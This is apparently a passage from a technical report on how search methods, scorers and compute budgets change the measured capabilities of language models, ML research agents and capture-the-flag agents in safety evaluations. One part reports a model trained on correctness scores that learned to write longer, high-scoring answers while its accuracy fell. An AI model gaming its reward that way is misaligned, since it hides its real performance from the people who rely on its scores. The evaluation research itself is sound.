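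All three models gained with the process reward model, each by about two standard errors if we treat the widths as independent runs. The losses with perplexity are less certain, at about one and a half standard errors for Llama and less for Mistral. If these losses are real, perplexity favoured wrong answers. A scorer that was pure noise would choose at random among the samples, which gives the same accuracy as taking one sample, so its curve would be flat like Qwen's.

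They also looked at 25 questions that Mistral answered correctly at width 1 and wrongly at width 4. The wrong answers consistently had better scores than the correct ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a search that selects for high scores will end with higher scores whether its answers are right or wrong. Many of the decisions were also close, which is more telling. In one biology problem, the search dropped the right path over a score difference of 0.009, and in 44% of 2,770 selections the top two candidates scored less than 0.1 apart.

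None of these tests went beyond a width of 4, where a single subject with a single random seed took about a week on one graphics processor. They therefore don't show where the process reward model would have stopped helping. Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, went much further on mathematics problems, with up to 100 continuations at each stage of the search. These are Llama-3.1-8B's results on a set of 500 problems:

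| What the scorer learned to predict | 4 continuations | 8 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each step is correct | 43.2% | 44.0% | 40.0% | 23.0% |
| The value of the current partial solution | 42.8% | 45.0% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| How the partial solution relates to the final outcome | 50.2% | 53.2% | 57.8% | 65.6% |
| How much the partial solution raises the chance of success | 57.4% | 60.0% | 68.0% | 73.6% |

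All four scorers used the same underlying language model. Zhou and colleagues propose the fourth. To train it, they gave small student models the beginning of a solution and measured how much more often the students solved the problem with it than without it. A scorer trained only on correctness is not trained to penalize steps that are correct but bring the answer no closer.

Their examples suggest that this was part of the problem. On one easy counting problem, the correctness scorer chose a 478-token solution that kept repeating itself after reaching the answer, while the fourth scorer chose a 195-token one. When they trained a model with only the correctness scores as its reward, it learned to write longer answers that scored well, and its accuracy fell. A search that can choose from a hundred continuations is likely to find some text of this kind.

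A smaller Qwen model also declined on another set of mathematics problems. Under the correctness scorer, it fell from 61.6% with 20 continuations to 42.3% with 100, while under the fourth scorer it rose from 68.6% to 71.4%. The researchers were testing their own method against rivals, so the ranking of the scorers needs independent confirmation. The size of the spread between scorers matters more to an evaluator than their ranking.

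In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried beam search on open questions in medicine and science. These questions have no single right answer, whereas in mathematics a program can at least check the final answer. A language model judged each partial response against a list of criteria written for that question, and a stronger model graded the final response. The smallest search generated four continuations per step and kept one, and the largest generated twenty and kept five.

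| Model and subject | Judge | No search | Smallest search | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, science | Qwen3-30B | 36.5 | 41.5 | 44.7 | 48.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | Qwen3-30B | 55.1 | 45.7 | 49.1 | 54.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | GPT-OSS-20B | 55.1 | 40.5 | 45.4 | 51.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | Qwen3-30B | 52.2 | 53.0 | 61.9 | 66.0 |

Every curve rises with the search budget, but for Llama on science even the largest search did slightly worse than a single response without search. An evaluator would have concluded that search hurts this model if they had tried only the smallest budget, or that it helps if they had looked only at the slope. Nobody knows whether a larger search would have done better than the single response.

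Judging complete responses worked more reliably. When the model wrote several whole answers and the judge picked one, the result beat a single response in all 32 settings, by 7.8 points on average with 4 answers and 17.2 with 40. It may be easier to assess a finished answer than to predict how a partial one will turn out. In the beam search, the judge also had access to the question's own criteria while choosing. Someone who wanted help with a dangerous task would seldom have such a list, so these gains may overstate what that person could achieve.

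### When every branch gives up

A search can also fail because none of its candidates are good. In *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?*, Li and Tao (2026) had Claude Haiku 3.5 answer questions by querying a database, with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the scorer. On 51 questions from one benchmark, a beam search of width 3 answered 27.5% correctly, while greedy decoding, a single run that always takes the most likely next token, answered 39.2%. On 49 questions from a second benchmark, the figures were 26.5% and 28.6%.

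When a query failed, for instance because the agent had used the syntax of a different database program, the agent would try another query in the greedy run. The beam search sampled three continuations with some randomness, but in all three the agent would apologize and say that it could not find the answer. This happened at 25 points in the search on the first benchmark. Li and Tao found no point in that search where the agent apologized in one continuation and retried in another, so the scorer could never select a retry over an apology. For 28 of the 51 questions, the search finally selected an apology as the answer.

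The survival rule does not cover this case because it assumes that each place in the beam gives an independent chance of a good path. Here the chance was close to zero for all three places at once, so even a perfect scorer would not have helped.

Li and Tao then let each new continuation see what the previous ones at the same point had tried and what had happened. This raised the score on the first benchmark from 27.5% to 39.2%, equal to the greedy run's, although with so few questions the gain could be due to chance. On a harder set of 69 questions about a large database of facts, which Sonnet answered itself, the same change raised beam search's score from 7.2% to 27.5%, too large a gain to attribute to chance.

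The beam search sampled at random and the greedy run did not, so comparing them mixes the effect of the search with the effect of the randomness. A single random run at the same setting would have shown how much of the loss came from the randomness alone. Five independent attempts with even more randomness included at least one correct answer for 49.0% of the questions on the first benchmark, so the model could often recover by starting again from the beginning, which this beam search did not allow.

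### How accurate a scorer has to be

Li and Tao present the give-up failure as a complement to an older finding about scorers. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (2024) separates the model that proposes plans from the model that judges them, the discriminator. A plan's score is the probability the discriminator gives to the word "Yes" when asked whether the plan is right. According to Li and Tao, the paper found that tree search does better than re-ranking only if the discriminator is at least 90% accurate. Re-ranking means writing several complete plans and taking the one with the highest score.

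The 90% figure is consistent with the example above, in which a precision of 0.7 and a width of 4 were enough for 92% success, because the two claims use different baselines. The survival rule compares a wide beam with a single path, whereas the 90% figure compares tree search with several complete attempts, which already gain from having a choice. A scorer can be good enough for tree search to beat one attempt but too poor for it to beat spending the same budget on many attempts.

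A discriminator's accuracy also differs from its precision, which is the share of approved candidates that are good. Suppose a discriminator is right 90% of the time about good and bad candidates alike. If half of the candidates are good, 90% of those it approves are good. If only one in twenty is good, only 32% of those it approves are good, because the bad candidates it wrongly approves outnumber the good ones. The same discriminator is therefore much less useful on hard tasks, where the policy produces few good candidates, and a threshold measured on one set of tasks does not carry over to another.

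Enthusiasm for search had grown the same year. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) stated their claim in their title, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. According to Dalal and colleagues' summary, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that the best way to use computation depends on the policy, the scorer and the difficulty of the problem. Results like these are a reason not to test a model with one search method at one width and treat the outcome as the effect of search.

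An evaluator can also do without a separate scorer. Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, used the probabilities that the policy already gives to its own next steps. Their method, Levin tree search, always extends the path with the lowest value of

depth / probability of the path.

If the tree contains a finished path ten steps deep with a probability of 1%, that path has a value of 1,000, and Levin tree search will reach some finished answer within 1,000 extensions. On three kinds of puzzle, with a fixed number of model calls, it matched or beat the other searches tested. This is surprising at first, because perplexity also comes from the model's own probabilities and was a poor scorer for Dalal and colleagues. One difference is that beam search discards an unlikely path for good, while Levin tree search only postpones it.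 Also, Levin tree search is guaranteed only to reach an answer, which may be wrong.

### What a flat or falling curve says about the model

A success rate that stays flat as the search widens is weak evidence that a model has reached its limit. With 100 continuations per stage, Llama solved 23.0% of the mathematics problems under one scorer and 73.6% under another, so a report based on the first scorer would have missed about fifty percentage points of the model's ability. A falling success rate is even clearer evidence against the scorer, because the model can do at least as well as it did in the narrower search, and the extra budget made the search choose worse answers.

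The discarded candidates usually show whether the scorer was at fault. If the search dropped correct paths that were in the pool, it was, and a better scorer would raise the curve. If no correct path ever appeared, the curve is evidence about the policy, but only under the prompt and sampling settings of the test. When Li and Tao changed the information available to each continuation, good paths appeared that had been missing before. For tasks with known answers, an evaluator can check whether the search dropped correct paths by continuing a sample of the discarded ones to the end and counting how many succeed.

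Dalal and colleagues suggest two checks that take less computation: comparing widths 1 and 2 on a small set of tasks, and measuring the gaps between the top scores. If the gaps are consistently tiny, the scorer is probably not good enough to make a wider beam useful. These checks help an evaluator avoid wasting computation, but they cannot show that a model is safe, because people who misuse the model may have a better scorer.

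## Backtracking inside a model's reasoning compared with parallel attempts

A reasoning model can backtrack without a scaffold or a scorer, but the tokens it uses on abandoned lines of thought could instead go toward several independent attempts. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, compared these two uses of compute on two puzzles. They trained small models from scratch, so they knew which ones had learned to backtrack. Backtracking did better than independent attempts on one puzzle and worse on the other.

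### Two puzzles and two kinds of training

In CountDown, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each exactly once. The first move picks one of 6 pairs and one of 4 operations, giving 24 possibilities and leaving three numbers. The second move has 12 possibilities and the third has 4, so there are 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 paths, each three moves long. In Sudoku, the player fills a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains the digits 1 to 9. Qin and colleagues used hard boards that start with about 20 of the 81 cells filled, so the player must fill about 60 more.

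The training examples came from a depth-first search program, which backtracks only when a path ends. To make 16 from 96, 11, 78 and 22, the program starts with 96 − 78 = 18. It then tries 22 − 11 = 11, but 18 and 11 give only 7 or 29. It goes back one move and tries 18 − 11 = 7, which leads to 15 or 29. It goes back again and tries 22 / 11 = 2, and then 18 − 2 gives 16.

The backtracking model trained on the full record, including the four dead ends, while the direct model trained on only the three lines of arithmetic that remain once the dead ends are removed. The program solved only 57% of the 500,000 CountDown problems, and the direct model trained only on those. On Sudoku, the program also used seven standard human strategies to rule out digits before guessing, and it solved 98% of the boards.

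### Matching the compute

Qin and colleagues tested both models on 200 new problems per puzzle. The backtracking model wrote a single trace of between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. The direct model made several independent attempts, scored with pass@k.

Giving both models the same number of tokens would have favoured backtracking. A language model processes each new token together with all the earlier ones in its text, so one long text costs more than several short ones of the same total length. Qin and colleagues therefore matched the number of arithmetic operations, which they estimated as

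N · L · [c · T + d · T(T + 1)/2],

where N is the number of attempts, L the number of layers in the model, T the tokens per attempt, d the size of the model's internal representation and c a fixed cost per token in each layer. With the dimensions of their CountDown model, one trace of 4,096 tokens costs as much as eleven attempts of 512 tokens, although eight such attempts contain the same number of tokens.

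### Why the result split

The direct model did better than the backtracking model on CountDown at every budget. The backtracking model solved 102 of the 200 CountDown problems with its full 4,096 tokens. On Sudoku, it did better than the direct model at every budget, though its lead shrank as the budget grew.

The backtracking model did worse than the direct model on CountDown partly because it copied a mediocre search. It made many mistakes on the same problems as the depth-first program, whereas most of the problems the direct model could solve took it fewer than ten attempts. As the models grew from 3 million to 144 million parameters, the direct model kept improving on CountDown while the backtracking model stayed level, close to the limit set by its training examples. On Sudoku, the training examples were far better than any of the models, and both kinds of model improved with size.

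The backtracking model also wrote out steps it could have computed internally. When Qin and colleagues removed one intermediate step from each path in the training examples, the new model performed nearly as well as the direct model. It solved 124 problems but failed on 19 that the original backtracking model had solved. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies also helped, but that model still did not outperform the direct one.

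Qin and colleagues attribute the difference between the puzzles mainly to search depth. To test this, they stacked two CountDown problems, so that the player uses four numbers to make a fifth and then combines it with three more to reach the final target. The direct model's lead shrank, and at some budgets the backtracking model did better. They also made the Sudoku search shallower by filling in ten more cells on each board. The backtracking model's lead shrank for models with 38 million parameters, but the results for models with 17 million were unclear.

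The stacked game is deeper, but the player also learns halfway through whether the first part is right, which may matter more than depth. If an attempt solves each half 10% of the time, independent attempts at the whole problem need 100 tries on average, while a search that keeps a solved first half needs about 20 tries of half the length. For the same reason, a long agent task with clear milestones should favour backtracking, but a task in which mistakes become visible only at the end may not, however many steps it has.

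The direct model also depended on a free and perfect verifier. When Qin and colleagues instead took the model's most common answer to each CountDown problem, accuracy was about the same as with a single attempt. Voting works poorly on CountDown because problems often have several correct solutions, but the result shows that much of the advantage of parallel attempts came from the verifier.

### What reinforcement learning changed

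Qin and colleagues then continued training both CountDown models on the same problems with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct solutions however the model found them. The backtracking model's accuracy rose from 51% to nearly 70%, well above the 57% of the program it had learned from, and its mistakes no longer matched the program's. Copying the program had limited the model's accuracy more than backtracking had.

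The direct model improved differently. It now solved just over 40% of the problems on the first attempt, but it could previously solve all of those problems within 64 attempts. Its attempts had also become so similar that making more of them added little. An evaluator comparing the two versions would therefore see a large gain in capability on single attempts, but a much smaller one if each version were allowed 64.

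Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, studied the same question with pretrained models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. They wrote training examples with a fixed number of backtracks, trained the models on them, and then applied reinforcement learning.

| Puzzle | Backtracks per example | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 0 | 38.9% | 38.6% | 37.6% |
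| Countdown | 1 | 69.7% | 59.4% | 63.0% |
| Countdown | 2 | 60.8% | 57.7% | 48.2% |
| Countdown | 3 | 32.4% | 31.4% | 44.4% |
| Sudoku | 0 | 14.4% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Sudoku | 1 | 0.0% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| Sudoku | 5 | 28.9% | 32.1% | 25.2% |
| Sudoku | 10 | 0.0% | 28.0% | 26.9% |

The best amount of backtracking was again higher for Sudoku than for Countdown. On an easier task, finding the rule that transforms a row of cells, training examples without backtracking worked best for all three models. The smaller Qwen model's two scores of zero were probably due to unstable training, since it scored 28.9% with five backtracks. Even so, including a few backtracks in the training examples changed Countdown scores by 20 to 30 points. How well a model searches internally therefore depends heavily on its training, and model size is a poor predictor of it.

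### How often a model backs out of a dead end

Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *BODHI*, measured backtracking directly. They trained two models on solved mazes, then with reinforcement learning in which a program checked each solution. They placed each model in about 2,500 dead ends, where the only useful move is to reverse the last one, and recorded the probability it gave to that move.

| Model | Training | Average probability of reversing | Dead ends with zero probability |
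|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | Solved mazes | 6.5% | 476 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Reinforcement learning added | 16.9% | 357 |
| Qwen3-8B | Solved mazes | 0.7% | 2,422 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning added | 15.4% | 1,824 |

Reinforcement learning helped both models, but they differ greatly in a way the averages don't show. Qwen's average chance of reversing in a dead end is 15.4%, but it has no chance in about 73% of dead ends and an average chance of about 57% in the rest. Even unlimited sampling of the next move would therefore find a reversal in only about 27% of dead ends. If the chance were 15.4% in every dead end, ten samples would include at least one reversal 81% of the time. More attempts from the same point are of little use to a model like this, but a scaffold that forces a return to an earlier state could help a lot.

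In another of their maze experiments, a scaffold reversed the effect of reinforcement learning on the Qwen model's score. Without the scaffold, the model solved 7.6% of 500 mazes before reinforcement learning and 13.0% after it. When the scaffold blocked moves into walls, the model solved 62.6% before and only 39.2% after. Reinforcement learning had taught the model to avoid walls but had also narrowed the range of routes it tried.

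They found a similar trade-off in mathematics. After reinforcement learning, models were more likely than before to reach the right answer when the researchers inserted an irrelevant step into a partial solution. But when two of the models continued 200 partial solutions 128 times each, they produced fewer distinct lines of reasoning than before the training, about 2 fewer per partial solution for Qwen and 8 fewer for Gemma. This loss of variety may be one reason parallel attempts add less for newer models in AISI's tests.

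### Looking ahead without using what it finds

A model's reasoning trace can contain a search that has little effect on its answer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, using a game in which players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board and try to get four in a row. They had 27 models play each other and obtained full reasoning traces for 14 of them. GPT-5 then converted each trace into a tree of the moves the model had considered.

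The trees averaged 1 to 3.5 moves deep, depending on the model. Earlier research estimated a depth of 4 to 6 for human players, but it inferred this from their moves, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Models that considered more first moves won more often. Looking further ahead made no measurable difference once the researchers accounted for this breadth.

They then tried to predict each model's choice from its tree using two formulas. One carried values back from the deepest positions, assuming that both sides play well. The other, a myopic formula, judged only the board immediately after each candidate move. The myopic formula fitted better for all 13 models with enough data. When the formulas gave different predictions and one was right, the myopic formula was right in 1,236 cases and the other in 512. The myopic formula still fitted better with a more general way of valuing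 positions, although three models then seemed to give deeper positions some weight.

In a second test, they deleted parts of three models' traces and had the models choose again. Removing the final decision and all discussion of the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of cases. Restoring only the paragraphs about the move itself, without the replies to it, reduced this to between 2.5% and 4.5%, and restoring deeper analysis made almost no further difference. This is weaker evidence than the fitted formulas, because a paragraph describing a move as strong may include the result of a deeper analysis, and restoring the paragraph would restore that result too.

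Results from one game are also a narrow basis for claims about planning in general, and the researchers could not analyse models whose developers publish only summaries of their reasoning. Still, a long reasoning trace with many hypothetical moves is poor evidence that a model has searched deeply in any useful sense.

### What a sweep over beam width can miss

External beam search adds less if the model already tries the same alternatives in its reasoning. *How Far are LLMs from Real Search?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports results on the Game of 24, which is CountDown with a fixed target of 24. GPT-4o solved 13% of problems with an ordinary step-by-step prompt. Beam search raised the average for GPT-4o and two other models without built-in search from 14% to 54%. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, solved 62% with no external search, and DeepSeek-R1 solved 17 of the 20 problems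 it attempted. These are different models, so the comparison doesn't prove that reasoning can replace beam search, but it suggests that the two overlap considerably.

Suppose an evaluator limits reasoning to 16,000 tokens per step and widens the beam from 1 to 8. If the extra branches mostly repeat alternatives the model has already rejected, the curve will be flat, and the evaluator may conclude that more search would not help. A single path with 128,000 tokens of reasoning per step would use the same number of tokens and might give a different result. In the four-in-a-row tournament, the open model GPT-OSS-120B built larger trees and won more games at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one, a gain the evaluator would have missed by varying only the beam width.

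A larger token budget helps only if the model uses it. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) had models answer mathematics and programming problems up to eight times, either independently or with earlier answers in view. Independent answers gave better results. Models that saw their earlier answers reasoned much less, sometimes averaging under 2,000 tokens despite having no limit, and often repeated themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted the same failing program as its fifth, seventh and eighth answers to one problem. Adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the input did not lower accuracy, so input length does not explain the gap. However, Gu and colleagues compared equal numbers of answers, so the independent attempts also used more compute.

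External search can still help, because a scaffold that carries out an action shows the model the action's real result, as in Koh's tests on websites. The scaffold also makes the model judge a position that it might have ignored in its own lookahead. To find out which kind of search a model lacks, an evaluator would have to vary both the beam width and the reasoning allowance, and compare settings that use the same amount of compute.

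## Machine-learning research agents under different search algorithms

An agent doing machine-learning research can run the program it has written and measure how well the program works. Developers test whether agents can do this research because a model that automated it could speed up the development of more capable models, perhaps so much that people could not build safeguards in time.

Tests of machine-learning research agents often use an explicit tree search. Each node is a complete program, so the scaffold can run and score it immediately. Backtracking also takes far less work than on a website, because the scaffold only has to open an older file.

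### AIDE and MLE-bench

*AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes a scaffold that chooses its next move by a fixed rule. It first asks the model for a set number of independent drafts. If a program crashes, the scaffold sends the code and error messages back for repair, up to a limit. Otherwise it takes the best-scoring program and asks for a single change, such as a different training method, so that it can measure its effect. The model sees a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history.

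The score, called the validation score, comes from labelled examples that the agent sets aside from its training data. When time runs out, AIDE submits the program with the highest validation score. The final grade depends on a separate test set whose answers the agent never sees.

MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in 2024, contains 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build predictive models. An agent earns a medal if its test score clears the bronze, silver or gold threshold on the human leaderboard. *Praxist* (2026) lists 22 tasks of low complexity, 38 of medium and 15 of high. The 22 low-complexity tasks form a subset called MLE-bench Lite. The standard budget is 24 hours on one graphics processor (GPU).

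In OpenAI's first tests, GPT-4o won medals in 4.4% of the 75 competitions with a general-purpose scaffold and 8.7% with AIDE. The stronger o1-preview won medals in 16.9% with AIDE. On the Lite tasks, AIDE raised o1-preview's medal rate from 7.6% to 36.4%. Part of this gain came from repairing programs that crashed rather than from search, and the share of runs that produced a valid submission rose from 64% to 92%.

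### Separating the operators from the search algorithm

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) splits AIDE into operators, which are the prompts that make the model draft, repair or improve a program, and a search algorithm, which picks the program to work on next. The paper varies the two separately.

The new operators, called AIRA, prompt the model for simple ideas first and more complex ones later. When the model improves a program, its prompt includes only earlier attempts to improve that program, which encourages variety. When it repairs one, the prompt includes the whole chain of earlier repairs, so the model is less likely to undo them. The prompts also encourage longer reasoning, and the model wrote about twice as many tokens as with AIDE's operators. The new operators therefore had a larger token budget, which is not apparent from the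 24-hour limit.

They combined these operators with three search algorithms. Greedy search, which AIDE uses, always improves the program with the best validation score. Evolutionary search keeps a population of programs, picks parents with probability proportional to their scores, sometimes combines two of them, and replaces the weakest programs with the offspring. Monte Carlo tree search starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the branch with the highest value of

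Q(v) + c · √(ln N(u) / N(v)),

where Q(v) is the average score in branch v, N(v) is the number of visits to it, N(u) is the number of visits to its parent, and c sets how strongly the search favours neglected branches. Suppose the parent has 20 visits and c is 0.25. A branch that averages 0.80 over 12 visits gets 0.925, while one that averages 0.72 over 3 visits gets 0.970. The search therefore tries the second branch, although its average is lower.

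These are the medal rates on MLE-bench Lite for the open model DeepSeek-R1, with 20 runs per task:

| Operators | Greedy | Monte Carlo tree search | Evolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 39.8% | No clear gain over greedy | No clear gain over greedy |
| AIRA | 45.5% | 47% | Above 39.8% |

Setting c to 0, 0.25 or 0.75 made almost no difference with AIDE's operators. With 440 runs per agent, the difference between two medal rates has a standard error of at most 3.4 points. The 5.7-point difference from the new operators is therefore probably real, but the 1.5-point difference from replacing greedy search could easily be due to chance. With OpenAI's o3 as the model, agents using greedy and Monte Carlo search again won medals at similar rates.

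A larger change came from the software and hardware environment. When Toledo and colleagues ran the original AIDE with o1-preview in their own environment, its medal rate was 45.9%, compared with 35.2% in OpenAI's published runs. A reader comparing agents from different laboratories could mistake this kind of difference for a better search method.

### Longer runs and misleading validation scores

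The agents' ranking also depended on when the search stopped. Greedy and Monte Carlo search with the AIRA operators differed noticeably after 3 hours, were about equal after 10, and differed again after 19. In a 90-hour repeat of the experiment, AIDE levelled off early. The two AIRA agents improved together for about 50 hours, after which the medal rate of Monte Carlo search fell. Greedy search kept improving to a peak of about 53%, then declined too.

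Validation scores kept rising even as medal rates fell. To measure the loss, Toledo and colleagues let the agents use test scores both to guide the search and to choose the final program. Medal rates rose by 9.4 points for Monte Carlo search, 12.4 for evolutionary search, 15 for greedy search with the AIRA operators and 16.6 for AIDE. Using test scores only for the final choice raised medal rates by 9 to 11.6 points. Most of the loss therefore came from agents that had already found a medal-winning program but submitted a different one.

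This loss makes an agent look weaker in a capability evaluation than it would be in use. A laboratory using the agent for real research could retest the best few programs on fresh data. This would probably help a good deal, because in the experiment, counting the best of the top three programs by validation score recovered much of the loss.

Toledo and colleagues attributed the falling medal rates to overfitting: the search had adapted its programs too closely to the validation data. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) later traced the decline to noise in the scores. The earlier agents chose their own validation examples and reported their own results, so a lucky choice of examples or a bug could give a poor program the highest score. Some bugs gave programs perfect scores, and the search then built on those programs.

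The new system fixed the validation examples in advance, hid the answers and scored every program in a separate container. It used one tenth of the labelled data to guide the search and another tenth to choose the final program. The main measure of success was percentile, the share of human entrants that the agent would have beaten. With self-reported scores, the average percentile was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72 hours. With the new scoring, it was 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72 hours.

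Choosing the final program with the same data that guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it with the tenth of the data held out from the search. It should have worked clearly worse if the agents had overfitted to the search data. The earlier plateau therefore came mostly from a fault in the scorer, similar to the one in the beam searches that picked confident wrong answers.

### Whether weak operators make better search pointless

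The search algorithm made little difference with AIDE's operators, which supports the claim that better search helps little when the operators are weak. But it also made little difference with the stronger AIRA operators, and noisy scores may have hidden its effect in both cases. More recent experiments suggest that the size of the budget and the quality of the scores matter more than the search algorithm.

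Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared operators that answer a single prompt with operators that are small agents, able to run code and fix errors before they submit a program. On eight GPUs, the agentic operators led by 5.5 percentile points after 3 hours, 3.2 after 24 and 2.3 after 72. The single-prompt operators seem to have slowed the search without limiting how well it could eventually do, but the standard errors are too large to be sure that the gap shrank.

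The same system's performance fell much more when its eight workers stopped sharing results. Each worker started every program from scratch, and the scaffold picked the best one at the end. After 72 hours, this method reached the 65th percentile, compared with the 76th for evolutionary search. A single GPU with evolutionary search reached the 63rd, so the other seven GPUs added very little when workers didn't share results.

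The choice of algorithm mattered less with a smaller budget. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) used a complete coding agent as the operator and gave it one GPU for 24 hours. The paper compared four ways of choosing the next step: continue from the latest program, improve the best one, balance good scores against neglected branches, or start afresh every time. The largest average difference between them was 2.7 percentile points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 6.6).

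The best search algorithm also depends on the tasks. *FML-bench* (2025), which tested agents on eight research problems, found that broad exploration worked best. *FML-bench* (2026), with 18 tasks, found that a simple greedy search nearly matched the best tree search. Greedy search tended to do well on tasks where many changes brought an improvement, and broader search on tasks where few did.

Strong operators are therefore not enough to make the search algorithm matter. The algorithm mattered most in an experiment with strong operators, reliable scores and 576 GPU-hours per task. A cleaner test of the original claim would compare search algorithms using weak operators and reliable scores, but neither Toledo's team nor Hambardzumyan's ran that test.

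### One long run or several short ones

In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, compared agents with human experts on RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks. Evaluators could use an agent's time allowance for one long run, or split it into several short runs and count the best result. Agents of the time did better with short runs, because a stuck agent gained more from a fresh start than from extra hours.

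Jiang and colleagues report that in METR's results, AIDE with o1-preview was ahead of the experts on average within six hours, but the experts later caught up. On a task to speed up a GPU program, AIDE found a faster solution than any of nine experts managed in 64 hours. It did poorly on tasks with large codebases or improvements that needed several steps, where it often repeated small fixes instead of trying a new strategy. Whether AIDE or the experts did better therefore depended on the time limit. It could also depend on how the agent's time is divided, because comparing the best of an agent's several runs with an expert's single attempt favours the agent.

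Long runs have since become more competitive. Brilliantov and colleagues let a coding agent work for 24 hours in a single session, with no outside search algorithm. It won significantly more medals than any of the four search methods they had tried, though its percentile was not clearly better than those of the two best methods. Independent attempts improved quickly at first and then more slowly.

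Selection explains part of the difference. The program the scaffold chose from independent attempts fell 6.8 percentile points short of the best one available, compared with 1.9 for the single session. Within one session, the agent kept using the same validation code, so its scores were easier to compare. When the researchers ran three sessions in parallel on 14 tasks, the best available result improved by 2.5 points, but the submitted result improved by only 1.3. Letting the three agents send each other messages lowered the submitted result by 7.6 points compared with a single session.

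The single session used many tokens because the agent reread its growing history at every turn. With the open model GLM 5.2, model use cost about $12 per run, compared with about $2 for a rival scaffold that regularly started new sessions. Hardware cost more than model use, at $24 to $85 per run.

### Where scores stand in 2026

*Pro² Agent* (2026) reports medals in 76.0% of the 75 MLE-bench competitions with 48 hours per task, compared with 16.9% for AIDE with o1-preview in 2024. The 76.0% figure comes from a single run per task. Toledo and colleagues recommend at least 10 runs, and preferably 20, because agents' rankings can change when there are only a few runs.

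On a subset of 30 tasks that OpenAI used for its GPT-5 safety report, Hambardzumyan and colleagues' system, using Gemini 3.1 Pro and eight GPUs, won medals in 54.4% of runs after 3 hours, 72.2% after 24 and 76.7% after 72. With GLM 5.2 and one GPU, the single session that Brilliantov and colleagues tested reached 62.5% in 24 hours, while the best of the more elaborate scaffolds they compared reached 47.1%.

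Evaluations that use old scaffolds can miss much of this progress. *MARS* (2026) reports that AIDE with Gemini 3 Pro Preview won medals in 17.8% of runs on 15 tasks, while another scaffold with the same model reached 40.0%. The two results come from different environments, but Brilliantov and colleagues offer a likely reason for the gap. In their tests, the largest improvement came from letting the model inspect the data and run code itself, which AIDE does not allow. An evaluator who kept AIDE for comparability could therefore seriously underestimate a current model.

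Medal rates can also hide progress, because they change only when a score crosses a medal threshold. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a competition in which 150 teams had perfect scores, so a program that scored 0.99996 won no medal. In the paper's comparison of agents, AIDE won gold twice as often as another agent, but its average percentile was 10.4 points lower.

High scores on MLE-bench do not prove that agents can do original research, because the competitions are public and models may have seen solutions in training. Brilliantov and colleagues also used NatureBench, a newer set of 40 open scientific problems. The single-session agent beat the best published result on 21.7% of them with GLM 5.2 and 26.7% with Kimi K3, counting the best program from each run.

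### Predicting the result of a larger budget

Few evaluators can afford 72 hours on eight GPUs for every task, so a forecast from cheaper runs would be useful. Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted their results with a formula for the average percentile P, given N parallel workers and t hours:

P = 100 · g / (g + 1), where g = α · log(γt + 1) · log(βN + 1).

For Gemini 3 Pro, they estimated α = 0.973, γ = 2.631 and β = 4.854. With base-10 logarithms, the formula gives 57 for one worker after 24 hours and 78 for eight workers after 72 hours, close to the measured 56.8 and 76.0. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, they kept the same β, estimated α and γ from runs with one and two workers, and predicted the results for eight workers with a typical error of 3.6 points.

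An evaluator could use this method to estimate what a well-funded group would achieve with more hardware. The method cannot show where a plateau would occur, because the formula assumes that P approaches 100 as the budget grows. The forecast also covered more workers over the same 72 hours, so its accuracy for longer runs is unknown.

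## Capture-the-flag agents under a fixed compute budget

In security exercises called capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, the agent looks for a hidden string, the flag. A verifier checks whether the agent has found it, so the noisy scores that misled machine-learning agents are not a problem.

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) asked how far someone with little money could raise the CTF score of one open model. They set a budget of 8 H100 GPU-hours, which cost less than $36 to rent. They also ruled out help from people or stronger models, so every improvement had to come from the model itself and the feedback it got on the tasks.

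### Two loops and five ways to spend the budget

The agent runs in two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model chooses an action, receives the result and adds both to its memory, until it finds the flag or has used N rounds. In the outer loop, the scaffold clears the memory and starts a new attempt, until one succeeds or the agent has made k attempts. With k = 10 and N = 20, the agent has at most 200 rounds per task.

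Wei and colleagues compared five ways to spend compute:

| Method | When the compute is spent | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | During the task | The agent gets more attempts (larger k) |
| More rounds | During the task | Each attempt can last longer (larger N) |
| Prompt refinement | During the task | After a failed attempt, the model writes advice for the next one |
| Self-training | Beforehand | The model trains on its own successful trajectories from practice tasks |
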